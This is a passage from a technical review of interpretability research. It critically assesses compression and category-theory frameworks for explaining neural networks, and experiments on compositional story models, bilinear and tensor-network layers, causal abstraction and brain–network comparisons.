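*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) applies this principle to sparse autoencoders. Sending one set of activations through an autoencoder requires specifying which features are active and how strongly. An autoencoder for GPT-2 has about 65 active features out of 25,000. With 7 bits for each strength and log₂ 25,000 ≈ 14.6 bits to identify each feature, this takes about 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 activations directly at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues concede that the comparison is slightly unfair because the autoencoder loses some information.

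Description length does not always favour the sparsest features. Suppose two independent features are each active on 10% of inputs. Recording which of them are active takes 0.94 bits per input on average. An autoencoder could learn three features, "only the first", "only the second" and "both". Fewer features would be active on average (0.19 instead of 0.20), but the description would take 0.95 bits. If the two original features instead occur together on 9% of inputs, the three-feature version takes only 0.60 bits and is the better choice.

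Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained autoencoders on images of handwritten digits and compared those with equal reconstruction error. The shortest descriptions used features that looked like pen strokes. Sparser autoencoders had features that resembled whole digits, and denser ones had features that resembled small fragments. This is some evidence that short descriptions can be easy to understand, but the autoencoders were trained on simple images rather than a trained network's activations, and the researchers judged the features by eye.

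### Labels that agree with behaviour

Gauderis and colleagues, who include Ayonrinde, combine description length with category theory. They start from a compositional model and write its functor, which assigns a function to each box, as ·. They then add two maps into human terms. The map I_S explains the boxes of the diagram, and the map I_C explains functions by what they do. The two must agree:

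I_S = I_C ∘ ·

For example, a researcher might label a box "adds 3" because of its place in a circuit. Someone who sees only a table of the box's inputs and outputs should give it the same label. If the table shows that the box adds 4, the condition fails. Tull and colleagues' definition of an interpretation did not include this check.

Under this condition, two diagrams that compute the same function must share an explanation, because I_C gives each function only one. For example, the two diagrams for f(g(x), g(x), y) would get the same explanation, even though only one of them computes g twice. Gauderis and colleagues criticise explanations based only on behaviour for this reason. A footnote avoids the problem by allowing both maps to be partial, so that I_C can explain individual boxes without having to explain the function of the whole network.

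Agreement is not enough for a good explanation, since "a mathematical function" is a correct label for every box. Gauderis and colleagues therefore add a condition called compositional faithfulness. One must be able to reconstruct the function in each box from its explanation, up to a chosen error ε. If I* is the map that does the reconstruction and d measures the difference between two functions, every box f has to satisfy

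d(f, I*(I_S(f))) ≤ ε.

This condition builds on a distinction between two kinds of faithfulness in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025). An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate results also match the network's activations at each layer. Suppose a network adds three numbers by first computing x₁ + x₂. An explanation that starts with x₂ + x₃ is behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful.

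According to Gauderis and colleagues, compositional faithfulness covers both kinds because correct parts combine into a correct whole. This is true if ε is zero, but otherwise the definition doesn't limit how much the errors can build up.

### Two costs and a bound

Gauderis and colleagues split the cost of an explanation in two:

- The representation cost is the number of bits needed to describe the diagram and the function in each box.
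- The interpretation cost is the number of bits needed to describe how those functions translate into human terms.

The representation cost depends only on the model, whereas the interpretation cost also depends on who is trying to understand it. Explanations must meet a minimum level of faithfulness, but faithfulness is not included in the sum of the two costs. Gauderis and colleagues can set this minimum because they know the network exactly, unlike a scientist with noisy data, and can measure how far an explanation deviates from it.

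The main theorem is that the shortest description of an explanation is never longer than the sum of the two description lengths. The idea of the proof is that anyone given the diagram, the functions in its boxes and the rules for translating them can write out the explanation, so the explanation cannot contain more information than these three things. The functor matters because it guarantees that the boxes and the wiring determine the function of the whole network.

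The proof as written applies I_C to the function of the whole network, so different diagrams can again have the same explanation. Translating each box separately and joining the results along the wires avoids this problem and gives the same bound. The theorem holds for any weights, including random ones.

The next step is to look for a better diagram by refinement, which in Tull and colleagues' sense keeps the functions the same. Gauderis and colleagues call a refinement compressive if it does not increase the representation cost. Under their parsimony criterion, a compressive refinement gives a more concise explanation if it reduces the representation cost by at least as much as it increases the interpretation cost. For example, a refinement that saves 80 bits of representation and adds 50 bits of interpretation lowers the total by 30 bits, whereas adding 100 bits of interpretation would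 raise the total by 20.

The criterion follows from subtracting one total from the other, so it adds nothing to the definition of the costs. It also compares upper bounds on the length of the shortest explanation. The bound could fall from 1,824 to 1,744 bits while the shortest explanation stays at 500 bits.

### Classifying animals and colours

Gauderis and colleagues illustrate the representation cost with a linear classifier. It has 64 input features, split across three wires of 8, 24 and 32, and four outputs, two for animals and two for colours. Each weight adds 8 bits, and each box or wire adds 16.

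| Diagram | Weights | Boxes and wires | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dense map | 256 | 3 | 2,096 |
| Entangled | 208 | 10 | 1,824 |
| Refined | 200 | 9 | 1,744 |

The dense map is a single box that connects every input to every output. In the entangled diagram, a box f maps the values on the first two wires to four numbers. The animal head takes these four numbers as input, while the colour head takes them together with the third wire. The refined diagram removes the wire from f to the colour head.

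The last step removes eight weights, because the wire carried four numbers to each of two colour outputs. The weights take 64 bits and the wire takes 16, for a total of 80 bits.

Behaviour stays the same only if the eight weights contributed nothing. Under the exact definition of a refinement, all eight must be zero, because the colour head has to compute the same function as before. Gauderis and colleagues also allow an approximate version that compares only the outputs of the whole network, so the weights can be nonzero if their effect is small enough. The example assumes that the two tasks do not interact. In a trained network, researchers would have to measure whether they do, and they would not need category theory to remove weights that do nothing.

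The result also depends on the number of bits assigned to each weight, box and wire. These constants can reverse the inequality, although Gauderis and colleagues write that their specific values matter less than its direction. Going from the dense map to the entangled diagram removes 48 weights and adds seven boxes and wires. At 2 bits per weight, this would save 96 bits but add 112, so the dense map would be the shorter description. The refined diagram is shorter than the entangled one whatever the constants, because the refinement only removes parts.

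An even shorter diagram is possible. In the refined classifier, the animal outputs depend on the first 32 features and the colour outputs on the other 32, so the dense map can be refined directly into two separate boxes with 64 weights each. With seven boxes and wires, this takes 1,136 bits, 608 fewer than the refined diagram. But the shorter diagram omits the box f and its four numbers, so if the network really computes those numbers, it is a worse account of how the network works.

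*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a different count that takes the original mechanism into account. Its example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs that always outputs "true". There are 256 possible inputs, so without an explanation the circuit's behaviour amounts to 256 bits of surprise. Part of the explanation is that the last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs. Including this takes 1 bit and reduces the total to about 107. The full explanation is that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other. It takes 23 bits, one for each place where the pattern holds, and leaves no surprise.

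ARC's count measures how well someone understands why this circuit behaves as it does. The shortest description of the behaviour alone would be "always true", which leaves out the gates.

### What each method leaves out

Gauderis and colleagues use refinement to place existing interpretability methods on five levels. A saliency map marks the parts of an input that the output is most sensitive to. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that imitates one layer using sparse features. A weight-sparse transformer is a transformer trained with most of its weights at zero.

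| Level | What must stay the same | What the method misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Saliency maps | no refinement takes place | any difference between networks that compute the same function in different ways |
| 1. Attention heads | the diagram itself | units that cross the boundaries of the architecture or lie inside one of its parts |
| 2. Transcoders | the function of each component, approximately | regularities that span several components |
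| 3. Attribution graphs | the function of the whole network, approximately | which original component does what, unless a further assumption connects them |
| 4. Weight-sparse transformers | nothing | the workings of any existing network, since researchers study the new one directly |

From level 1 to level 4, researchers have more freedom to find natural parts, but those parts become harder to trace back to the original network. Organising the methods this way is useful. For example, it could prevent someone from criticising an attribution graph for failing to identify a particular layer's role, when the method was never meant to match layers one by one. However, the level 3 label "attribution graphs" covers more than one method, because Gauderis and colleagues cite a paper there on crosscoders, which are sparse dictionaries shared between layers.

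Requiring an explanation to match only the outputs of the whole network also admits bad explanations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for methods that divide a network's weights into components. Someone could invent a separate component for every training input and choose its weights so that it gives the right output for that input. The result would match the network on all the training data without anyone having to look inside the network.

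Description length would count against this table because its size grows with the number of inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues instead exclude it by requiring that, for any given input, one can remove any combination of the components that input does not need without changing the output much. The table fails this requirement because the components for other inputs interfere when only some of them are removed.

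### Are shorter descriptions easier to understand?

The representation cost can be counted, but nobody has measured the interpretation cost. To link the two, Gauderis and colleagues assume a code they call comonotonic, under which a model whose representation is at least as short as another's also has an interpretation cost that is no higher. Every compressive refinement then meets the parsimony criterion, since neither cost rises.

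This guarantee is close to circular, because compression is guaranteed to make explanations easier for people only when shorter descriptions are already easier for them. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that the code in the classifier example is not comonotonic. They argue separately, and plausibly, that cutting the wire in that example does not make the parts harder to interpret.

They justify the search for a comonotonic code with a conjecture from Ayonrinde and Jaburi called explanatory optimism. The weak form holds that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligence within some class of complexity, and the strong form holds that they can understand all of it. The conjecture would fail if networks relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which a machine uses but no explanation could make clear to people. They consider the weak form necessary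 for interpretability research to succeed, but they don't argue that it is true and haven't yet defined the class of complexity.

Even if the conjecture is true, it does not provide the code. With enough time and help, people might be able to understand every part of a network and still find the shortest description among the hardest to follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file does not obviously give more understanding than the original file.

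One of Gauderis and colleagues' replies is that none of their formal results assume explanatory optimism. With a comonotonic code, if the parts of a network have no simpler interpretation, the search for a compressive refinement will fail, and that failure is informative. This is correct only for a comonotonic code, because with an ordinary code the search can succeed and return parts that nobody understands.

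One proposal for readers who do not want to treat optimism as a belief is to treat it as a hope. Statistical theory lets them choose a code that compresses well if the hope is justified and keeps its worst-case guarantees if it is not. Those guarantees cover the number of bits but do not ensure that anyone can understand the result.

A more practical reply is that compression has often produced interpretable parts, as in work on sparse networks and transcoders. The pen strokes in the digit experiment fit this pattern. Such results are a reason to keep trying compression, but do not show which code to use. Sparse autoencoders shorten the description of a network's activations, while the method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) shortens the description of the weights used on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues, whose method also works on weights, would prefer a short description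 of the computation itself, but they write that a principled general measure of a component's computational simplicity "remains an open problem".

Gauderis and colleagues also respond to the worry that splitting a network into simple boxes might produce too many to manage. They cite a theorem that deep networks of moderate size can approximate any function composed of moderately many simple ones, each depending on only a few variables. "Moderate" here means growing no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If that power is the square, a problem of size 1,000 allows a million boxes. The theorem also does not show that a trained network computes the function this way, or that anyone could find the boxes.

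Another difficulty is that ordinary description length ignores how long it takes to work something out. A program of a few lines can print a million digits of π, but a person who reads it still doesn't know the last digit. Gauderis and colleagues accept that this makes description length a poor model of human readers, and point to epiplexity, a measure of structure for observers with limited computing power, as a possible improvement.

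They presented the framework at a workshop on compositional learning at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Their only numerical example is the classifier, which they calculated by hand, and they report no experiments on trained networks. They suggest automating the search for refinements with tensor networks, which break large arrays of numbers into smaller connected ones. According to the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), interpretability is among the least developed uses of tensor methods.

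For now, the framework is a proposal about what to optimise. Category theory clearly defines a refinement, but the choice of code determines which explanation has the shortest description, and category theory does not supply a code.

### Defining interpretability by four symmetries

Researchers in the field do not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes. At the same workshop, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, proposed a definition without description length. A model is interpretable for a particular user if it satisfies four conditions, which they call symmetries:

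- **Inference equivariance:** the user can predict the model's outputs. Translating an input into the user's terms and then predicting gives the same result as running the model and then translating its output.
- **Information invariance:** a much smaller summary of the input keeps everything relevant to the output.
- **Concept-closure invariance:** translations between the model's terms and the user's preserve meaning. Translating "black" as the French "noir" passes, because both words apply to the same objects, while "un" fails.
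- **Structural invariance:** the model belongs to a class of models that the user can reason about.

Inference equivariance is another commuting square, with a person's mental model on one side. Checking it case by case is impractical even for black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, because there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 10³⁰. The summary in the second condition is meant to make the check manageable.

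To illustrate structural invariance, Barbiero and colleagues describe a model whose output is probably 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A student who can reason only about weighted sums cannot simulate the model, but a researcher who can also handle functions with a bend, such as max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), can. The model is therefore interpretable for the researcher but not for the student.

The definition excludes many common methods. Feature attribution, which scores each part of the input, fails information invariance because it doesn't guarantee a smaller summary. Decision trees fail concept closure if they work on single pixels. Models fail structural invariance if an arbitrary deep network connects their concepts to the output, and Barbiero and colleagues include sparse autoencoders in this group.

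This standard is reasonable for designing a model but less helpful for understanding an existing language model. Such a model will almost certainly fail it, and the definition gives no way to tell which of two partial explanations is better. Gauderis and colleagues make much the same objection and argue that a score is more useful than a strict condition. They also claim that their framework recovers counterparts of all four symmetries. For instance, a low representation cost corresponds to information invariance, and a low interpretation cost to concept closure. They do not prove these analogies, and the second relies on the interpretation cost, which nobody has measured.

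Barbiero and colleagues respond to the view that interpretability has no universal definition because it depends on the user. They point out that three of their four symmetries already refer to the user. They also respond to the objection that four symmetries may not be enough, saying that researchers can refine or extend the list. This makes it hard to refute their hypothesis that the four suffice. Like Gauderis and colleagues, they report no experiments.

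Their first symmetry suggests a way to test whether shorter descriptions help people predict a network's behavior, which the description-length framework leaves open. Researchers could take two equally faithful refinements of the same trained network, one with a much shorter description, and give each to a different group of people. Both groups would predict the network's outputs on new inputs and after interventions on its parts. If the group with the shorter description did no better across many such pairs, the code would not be comonotonic for those readers, and there would be no reason to expect further compression with it to produce better explanations.

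## Experiments on systems designed from categorical principles

Researchers who start from category theory have mostly experimented on systems whose structure they chose themselves. They therefore don't have to find the system's parts, which is one of the hardest problems in interpretability. They still have to test whether the parts learn functions that people can understand, and whether the structure helps with unfamiliar inputs.

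### Stories wired by grammar

Duneau examined both questions with models that read short stories. The models follow DisCoCirc, a framework that turns a text into a string diagram. Each person, place or object has a wire, and each verb is a box on the wires of the nouns it involves. In "Alice moved to the park. Alice grabbed the milk", the box for "moved to" sits on the wires for Alice and the park, and the box for "grabbed" then sits on the wires for Alice and the milk. The models are compositional by construction because grammar determines how the boxes are wired together, while training determines what each box does.

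The stories extend task 6 of bAbI, a set of artificial reading tests. Eight people walk between eight places and pick up or drop four objects, and every question is whether a given person is in a given place. The objects never affect the answer. The model turns the question into two statements, such as "Andrew is in the park" and "Andrew is not in the park", and chooses the one whose diagram overlaps more with the story's.

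In the quantum version, each noun is a qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, and the boxes are small quantum circuits, which were simulated exactly on ordinary computers. In the neural version, each noun is a list of numbers and the boxes are small neural networks. Wires are combined by joining their lists, so five nouns with 12 numbers each have 60 numbers in total. Five qubits instead have a joint state of 2⁵ = 32 numbers, which usually cannot be split into one piece per noun.

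Duneau ran four tests:

- **Productivity:** the test stories are longer than the training stories.
- **Substitutivity:** synonyms replace some of the words, such as "journeyed" for "went".
- **Systematicity:** known people and places appear in new combinations.
- **Overgeneralisation:** some training stories come with wrong answers, to see whether the model memorises them or applies the general rule anyway.

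The score for the first three is (1 − 2 × drop) × training accuracy, where the drop is accuracy on the training stories minus accuracy on the test stories. A model with 95% accuracy on the training stories and 75% on the test stories scores (1 − 2 × 0.20) × 0.95 = 0.57.

| Test | Quantum | Neural |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | about 0.52 | about 0.52 |
| Substitutivity | about 0.65 | about 0.65 |
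| Systematicity | above 0.6 | at most 0.5 |

The two versions score within 5% of each other on productivity and substitutivity but differ by at least 10% on systematicity. The scores understate the models' performance, since a model that guesses on every story gets 0.5. On productivity and substitutivity, accuracy fell from 90–97% in training to 70–80% in the test, still well above guessing.

The gap on systematicity may have little to do with quantum circuits. The non-linear neural model did no better than guessing there, but it represented each noun with only two numbers, and the linear model reused settings from another task because there was no time to tune everything. The quantum models did need less tuning. They also overgeneralised as a rule-following model should when up to 30% of the training answers were wrong. The neural model showed no clear trend, and its accuracy dropped about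 as much on new stories when all the training answers were correct as when half were wrong.

Both versions have the grammar built in, and Duneau did not train a network without it on the same stories. The scores therefore compare two ways of filling in a diagram but do not measure how much the diagram itself helped.

### Reading the story model part by part

Duneau then examined the components of the quantum model from the productivity test. As expected, words with the same meaning mostly had similar boxes, but the verbs of movement fell into two groups, even though they all mean the same in this task. All the people had nearly the same starting state, and so did all the places. This is not necessarily a fault, because separate wires keep the people distinct.

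The experiment then compared short story fragments. If two fragments should lead to the same answer about Andrew and the park, their states should overlap strongly when compared with respect to that question. An overlap of 1 means the model treats the fragments as equivalent, and 0 means it separates them completely.

| First piece | Second piece | Same answer? | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew goes to the park | Andrew goes to the kitchen | no | near 0 |
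| Andrew goes to the park | Clara goes to the park | no | large for "is in the park", 0 for "is not" |
| Andrew goes to the kitchen, then the park | Andrew goes to the park | yes | about 0.5 |
| Andrew goes to the park, then Clara does | Andrew goes to the park | yes | about 0.5 |
| Clara goes to the park, then Andrew does | Andrew goes to the park, then Clara does | yes | low |

Each row tests an equation between diagrams. Explanations by rewriting need such equations to hold, but several of the necessary ones fail here. A plausible cause of the failure in the third row is that the quantum circuits are reversible, so they cannot easily erase Andrew's earlier location.

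Duneau concludes that the model answers something closer to "Is somebody in the park?" than "Is Andrew in the park?". If this is right, the model should tend to say "yes" when Clara goes to the park and Andrew goes to the kitchen, although the correct answer is "no". The model's errors are consistent with this, since it usually went wrong when another person had gone to the place in question, most often by answering "yes". Longer stories contain more such visits, which would explain why accuracy falls with length.

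This explanation accounts for the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. It is weaker than a prediction, because Duneau already knew that accuracy fell with length and checked the errors after forming the explanation. A stricter test would count how often the "somebody" rule and the model give the same answer on new stories.

### Layers that multiply

Another way to make a network readable is to remove the functions that make its weights hard to interpret. An ordinary layer passes weighted sums through a nonlinear function such as max(0, x). A bilinear layer instead computes two weighted sums and multiplies them. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) shows how to interpret such layers from their weights alone.

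Every output of a bilinear layer is a sum of products of two inputs, each with its own weight. One can collect these weights in a symmetric matrix Q and rewrite the output exactly as

xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …,

where the v's are perpendicular directions (the eigenvectors of Q) and the λ's say how much each one counts. Take an output that is simply x₁x₂. It equals ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². If only one input is 1 and the other is 0, the two terms cancel. If both are 1, the result is 1. So one positive and one negative term of the same size make an "and".

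Pearce and colleagues found this pattern in a six-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. One feature requires both a negation such as "not" and an input feature that makes negative words more likely. When active, it makes positive words more likely. Its matrix has two outlying λ's, 0.62 and −0.66. Those two terms alone correlate at 0.66 with the feature's activity, or 0.76 on inputs where it is active.

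The paper describes this circuit as cherry-picked. A broader check covered many features in three language models, the largest with 16 layers. For most features, two terms were enough for a correlation above 0.75, again counting only inputs where the feature was active.

The results on images are clearer. In networks that classify handwritten digits, the leading directions look like pen strokes or whole digits. Separate training runs produced similar directions (cosine similarity 0.8 to 0.9), and keeping only a handful per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. Another task, which had a known answer, was to classify images by whether they resembled a particular "1" or its negative. A single large λ revealed the target image without any use of the training data. Researchers had earlier found the target in an ordinary network, but they used the training data and a hint.

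Making language models bilinear seems to reduce their performance only a little. Bilinear models reached the same loss as conventional ones for equal training time and a slightly worse loss for equal data. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) reports that fine-tuning can turn TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, into bilinear variants. TinyLlama is far larger than the story models, though still small for a language model. Interpreting a bilinear model is harder than making one. In deep models, Pearce and colleagues needed sparse autoencoders to supply meaningful output directions, so the method still depends on data.

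Category theory plays no part in their main argument, which uses standard linear algebra.

### A whole network as one tensor

Category theory has a larger role in the follow-up paper, *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025), which stacks bilinear layers into a χ-net and describes it with string diagrams. Each layer copies its input and feeds both copies into a bilinear map. Copying is the only non-linear step. Drawing the copies separately unfolds three layers into a tree with 2³ = 8 copies of the input at the bottom, and everything above them is linear in each copy. The χ-net can be trained as an ordinary deep network and analyzed as a tensor network.

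The analysis looks for the directions between layers that matter to the whole network, whereas a local method examines one layer's weights at a time. Dooms and colleagues tried the analysis on a three-layer network, with 256 numbers per layer, that recognises digits in photographs of house numbers. This table gives the effective number of dimensions at each of the four boundaries between the network's parts.

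| Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer at a time | 83.4 | 165.9 | 100.5 | 229.2 |
| Whole network | 2.1 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 5.7 |

Removing about 70% of the dimensions did not reduce accuracy, and removing about 90% reduced it slightly. The first two layers were almost linear, with around 90% of their weight (measured by the norm) on products with a constant. This made it possible to trace the last layer's main directions back to the image, where they look like the digits they represent. In one case, the input was a 3 that resembled a 9. The strongest feature favoured 9, but many weaker ones counted against it, and the network classified the image as a 3 by a small margin.

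A χ-net scored 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points below a conventional network at every depth tested (for example, 85.4% against 87.3% with three layers), so the abstract's claim of equal accuracy is overstated. Both networks scored far above the 23% of a purely linear model.

This is the strongest argument in these experiments for looking at composition, since the local method misses nearly all of the simple structure. However, the algorithm adapts an established technique for tree-shaped tensor networks, and someone who knew that technique could have found the algorithm without category theory. The diagrams do make it easy to see that only copying prevents the network from being such a tree.

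The analysis is also hard to scale because the computing resources it needs grow with the fourth power of the layer's width. Going from 256 to 4,096 numbers multiplies them by 16⁴ = 65,536. Dooms and colleagues acknowledge that deeper models may also have interactions across many layers that remain hard to read. Some tensor methods leave the original network unchanged. For example, *Tensor Methods for Language Models* describes PolySAE, which adds products of two and three features to a sparse autoencoder's decoder, using roughly 3% more parameters on GPT-2 small.

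### Learning an abstraction from observations

The remaining experiments use category theory to choose a constraint on a learning problem. In *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025), D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues tried to learn the map from a detailed causal model to a coarse one without performing interventions or knowing either causal graph, though they assumed some knowledge of which detailed variables belong to which coarse variable.

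Their principle is that translating a coarse state into a detailed one and back should return the original state. Suppose a coarse value c becomes the detailed pair (0.6c, 0.8c), and the abstraction multiplies the first entry by 0.6 and the second by 0.8, then adds the results. The round trip gives 0.36c + 0.64c = c. Translating a detailed state into a coarse one and back can lose detail. For example, the pair (1, 0) becomes 0.6 and returns as (0.36, 0.48).

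D'Acunto and colleagues tested three algorithms on artificial data with 12 detailed variables and 2, 4 or 6 coarse ones. When they supplied the full grouping of the variables, all three algorithms correctly kept it. But with only 2 coarse variables, the learned weights were often far from the true ones, because many maps fit the same data. They also supplied only part of the grouping in a smaller problem with 4 detailed and 2 coarse variables, and there only one algorithm consistently returned a valid grouping.

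They also ran that algorithm on brain scans of one person, divided into 45 regions. It recovered a map to 14 larger regions when given the grouping. For a map to 8 functional networks, it found the right grouping when there was little uncertainty about it but made mistakes when there was more. The scans were real, but the researchers produced the coarse data using a map they had chosen, so the experiment tests whether the algorithm can recover that map.

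All three algorithms use the principle, and none is compared with a method that lacks it, so its contribution is unknown. The linear version is also stricter than the principle, because it requires the directions of the map to be perpendicular and of length 1, partly to make optimisation easier. Adding up the votes in a group, as in the petition example, satisfies the general principle, since one can spread a total evenly over the voters and add it up again. But 33 weights of 1 have length √33, so the map does not satisfy the linear version unless someone rescales the total. Geiger and colleagues' rotations of a network's activations already have perpendicular directions of length 1, and they did not need this principle to obtain them.

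None of these experiments involved a neural network. The principle could guide a search for alignment maps, but it would not by itself prevent overfitting, because any invertible map passes the round-trip test.

### Recognising movement from a phone

In *Learning with Category-Equivariant Representations for Human Activity Recognition*, Maruyama used commuting squares to design features for motion sensors. The task is to recognise six activities from short recordings by a phone's accelerometer and gyroscope. The category contains shifts in time, changes in each sensor's strength, and a hierarchy from a sensor's three axes to the overall magnitude of its signal, and then to a total for both sensors. The features are fixed formulas that make all the squares commute, and the only trained part is a simple linear classifier on top of them.

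Training used undistorted recordings. For the test, Maruyama shifted the recordings, changed their strength and rotated the axes at random. The table shows average accuracy over five sets of distortions.

| Features | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Raw signals | 17.7% |
| Shifts and strength only | 44.1% |
| Hierarchy, without correcting for strength | 59.0% |
| Both | 64.2% |

Blind guessing among six activities would be right about 17% of the time, so the raw signals were useless after distortion. The full set of features did much better, with 74 numbers instead of 768. But the baseline is weak. The experiment doesn't include a classifier trained on distorted examples or a network built for ordinary symmetry groups. It also doesn't report accuracy on undistorted recordings, which would show how much accuracy is lost by making the features invariant.

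The category also contributes less to the largest improvement than it seems to. Magnitude helps because it stays the same when the phone turns, but the category's arrows do not include rotations. If the hierarchy added the three axes instead, all its squares would still commute, even though the sum can change when the phone turns. For example, if a turn changes the reading from (3, 4, 0) to (0, 0, 5), the magnitude stays at 5 but the sum drops from 7 to 5. The protection against rotation comes from the formula for length, which engineers would choose anyway.

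### From designed systems to ordinary ones

If category theory deserves credit for the constraints it leads people to, the case is strongest for the χ-net, because the diagrams shaped its architecture. The case is weaker for the phone features, because the important choice came from outside the category, and for the semantic embedding principle, because nobody has compared it with an alternative.

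The experiments support the modest claim that built-in compositional structure can make a model easier to interpret, and that the right constraint can help it handle unfamiliar inputs. But structure does not ensure that training finds the intended function, since the story model confused Andrew and Clara even though it had separate wires for them.

There is even less reason to expect ordinary training to produce such parts. A conventional network has no grammar to assign its wires, and the exact formulas for bilinear layers do not apply to it. Replacing its layers, as with TinyLlama, produces a more readable model, but that model, like a weight-sparse transformer, is a different network from the original.

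## Measurements on networks trained in the ordinary way

Ordinary training does not optimize for categorical structure, but it might produce some if maps that compose or squares that commute help a network with its task. The clearest cases come from small networks trained on the multiplication tables of groups. The evidence from vision networks and language models is less direct. Among the studies discussed here, only Kamitani's takes its question from category theory, although some results from the others bear on it.

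### Comparing changes in brains and vision networks

Suppose a person and a vision network both see a picture of a rock and then one of a dog. Studies comparing brains with networks usually measure how well brain activity predicts the network's activations for each picture. Kamitani asks whether the changes from rock to dog match. If they match, changing the brain activity and then translating it into activations should give the same result as translating first and then changing the activations.

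To describe the change itself, Kamitani needs a reference outside both systems. He uses an embedding space, in which a separate AI model assigns a list of numbers to every picture. The difference Δ between two pictures' lists stands for the change from one picture to the other. He then fits four linear maps:

- Φ_B predicts the change in brain activity from Δ
- Φ_M predicts the change in the network's activations from Δ
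- η translates brain activity into activations
- η′ translates activations into brain activity.

If the square commutes, η(Φ_B(Δ)) equals Φ_M(Δ). The Naturality Violation Score compares the average distance between the two with the distance after shuffling:

NVS_η = mean ‖η(Φ_B(Δ)) − Φ_M(Δ)‖ / mean ‖η(Φ_B(Δ)) − Φ_M(Δ′)‖

Here Δ′ is the change for a different, randomly chosen pair of pictures. If the two routes end 2 units apart on average, and 5 units apart after shuffling, the score is 0.4. A score of 0 means the square commutes exactly, and 1 means the match is no better than chance. Kamitani calculates the same ratio for η′ and averages the two.

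The score can also measure a single kind of change, such as from inanimate to animate. To do this, Kamitani finds the direction in the embedding space that best predicts whether a picture shows an animal, and keeps only the part of Δ along that direction.

He first tried the score on artificial data with a known answer. Each of 1,500 stimuli had five independent factors: horizontal position, vertical position, scale, angle and colour. An artificial brain kept all five, while four artificial models kept different factors.

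| Factors the model keeps | Score for position | Score for the other three | Score for all changes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Position only | 0.02 | about 0.57 | 0.32 |
| All except position | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| None | 0.58 | about 0.58 | 0.57 |

The scores for single factors correctly show what each model lacks. Canonical correlation analysis, a standard similarity measure, gives 0.99 for all three models that retain at least one factor, so it does not distinguish them.

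However, the model that keeps nothing should score about 1, and it scores 0.57. This is probably because the artificial brain is almost a linear copy of the five factors. Predicting the model's activations from the brain is then nearly the same regression as predicting them from the factors, so the two routes agree even if both predictions are fitted noise, and the ratio is near 0. The failure shows only in the opposite direction, from model to brain, where the ratio is near 1. The score averages the two ratios, which gives about a half. A score of 0.5 or 0.6 is therefore weaker evidence of shared structure than its distance from 1 suggests.

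### Animacy and five other changes

For the main test, Kamitani used existing fMRI recordings of five people looking at photographs. He fitted the maps on 1,200 pictures and tested them on 50 others, which give 50 × 49 = 2,450 ordered pairs. The recordings cover five visual regions of the brain, from V1, where the cortex starts processing visual input, to a group of higher areas. He used eight layers from each of three networks, AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16.

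He used three embedding spaces. CLIP-text came from the captions of the pictures, DINOv2 from a model trained on images without labels, and DreamSim from a model tuned to people's judgements of similarity.

| Change | Average over the three spaces | DreamSim only |
|---|---|---|
| Animacy | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Texture energy | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Spatial frequency (fine or coarse detail) | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Luminance | 0.61 | 0.45 |
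| Curvilinearity (curved or straight edges) | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Real-world size | 0.72 | 0.59 |

Animacy had the lowest score of the six properties in all five people, but the gap between 0.39 and 0.52 exaggerates its lead. Kamitani checked whether each embedding space could predict each property in held-out pictures, and DINOv2 could not predict texture energy. He marked combinations that failed this check as invalid tests but kept them in the averages. Without DINOv2, texture energy scores 0.45. With DreamSim, the only space that passed the check for all six properties, the gap is smaller, at 0.37 against 0.40.

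The location of the matches is a firmer result. Changes in luminance and detail generally match best between early visual regions and shallow layers, while changes in animacy and size generally match best between higher regions and deep layers. Kamitani fixed the analysis using one person's data before looking at the other four, and the pattern held for them. None of 10,000 random relabellings of the properties produced as strong a contrast. Earlier studies had found a similar ordering of regions and layers, but not separately for each kind of change.

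The scores are less clear as evidence about trained networks. The choice of network accounts for about 0.1% of the variance in the scores, while the kind of change accounts for 40%. Kamitani did not include an untrained vision network, which could show whether training affects the scores. Random weights may preserve some of the similarities between pictures, as they did with the circle of hues.

The result also depends on the embedding space used as a shared reference. When Kamitani looked for an animacy direction separately in the brain and in the network, without this reference, the score rose from 0.39 to 0.83. He concludes that the test needs a common reference to compare the same change in both. This is reasonable, but the score then measures agreement among the brain, the network and an embedding space that the researcher chose.

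Another limitation is that the maps Φ_B and Φ_M are linear. In a check on one person and AlexNet, Kamitani replaced them with small neural networks. The animacy score changed by up to 0.30 for some combinations of region and layer, but the ranking of the properties stayed the same in the two combinations he examined.

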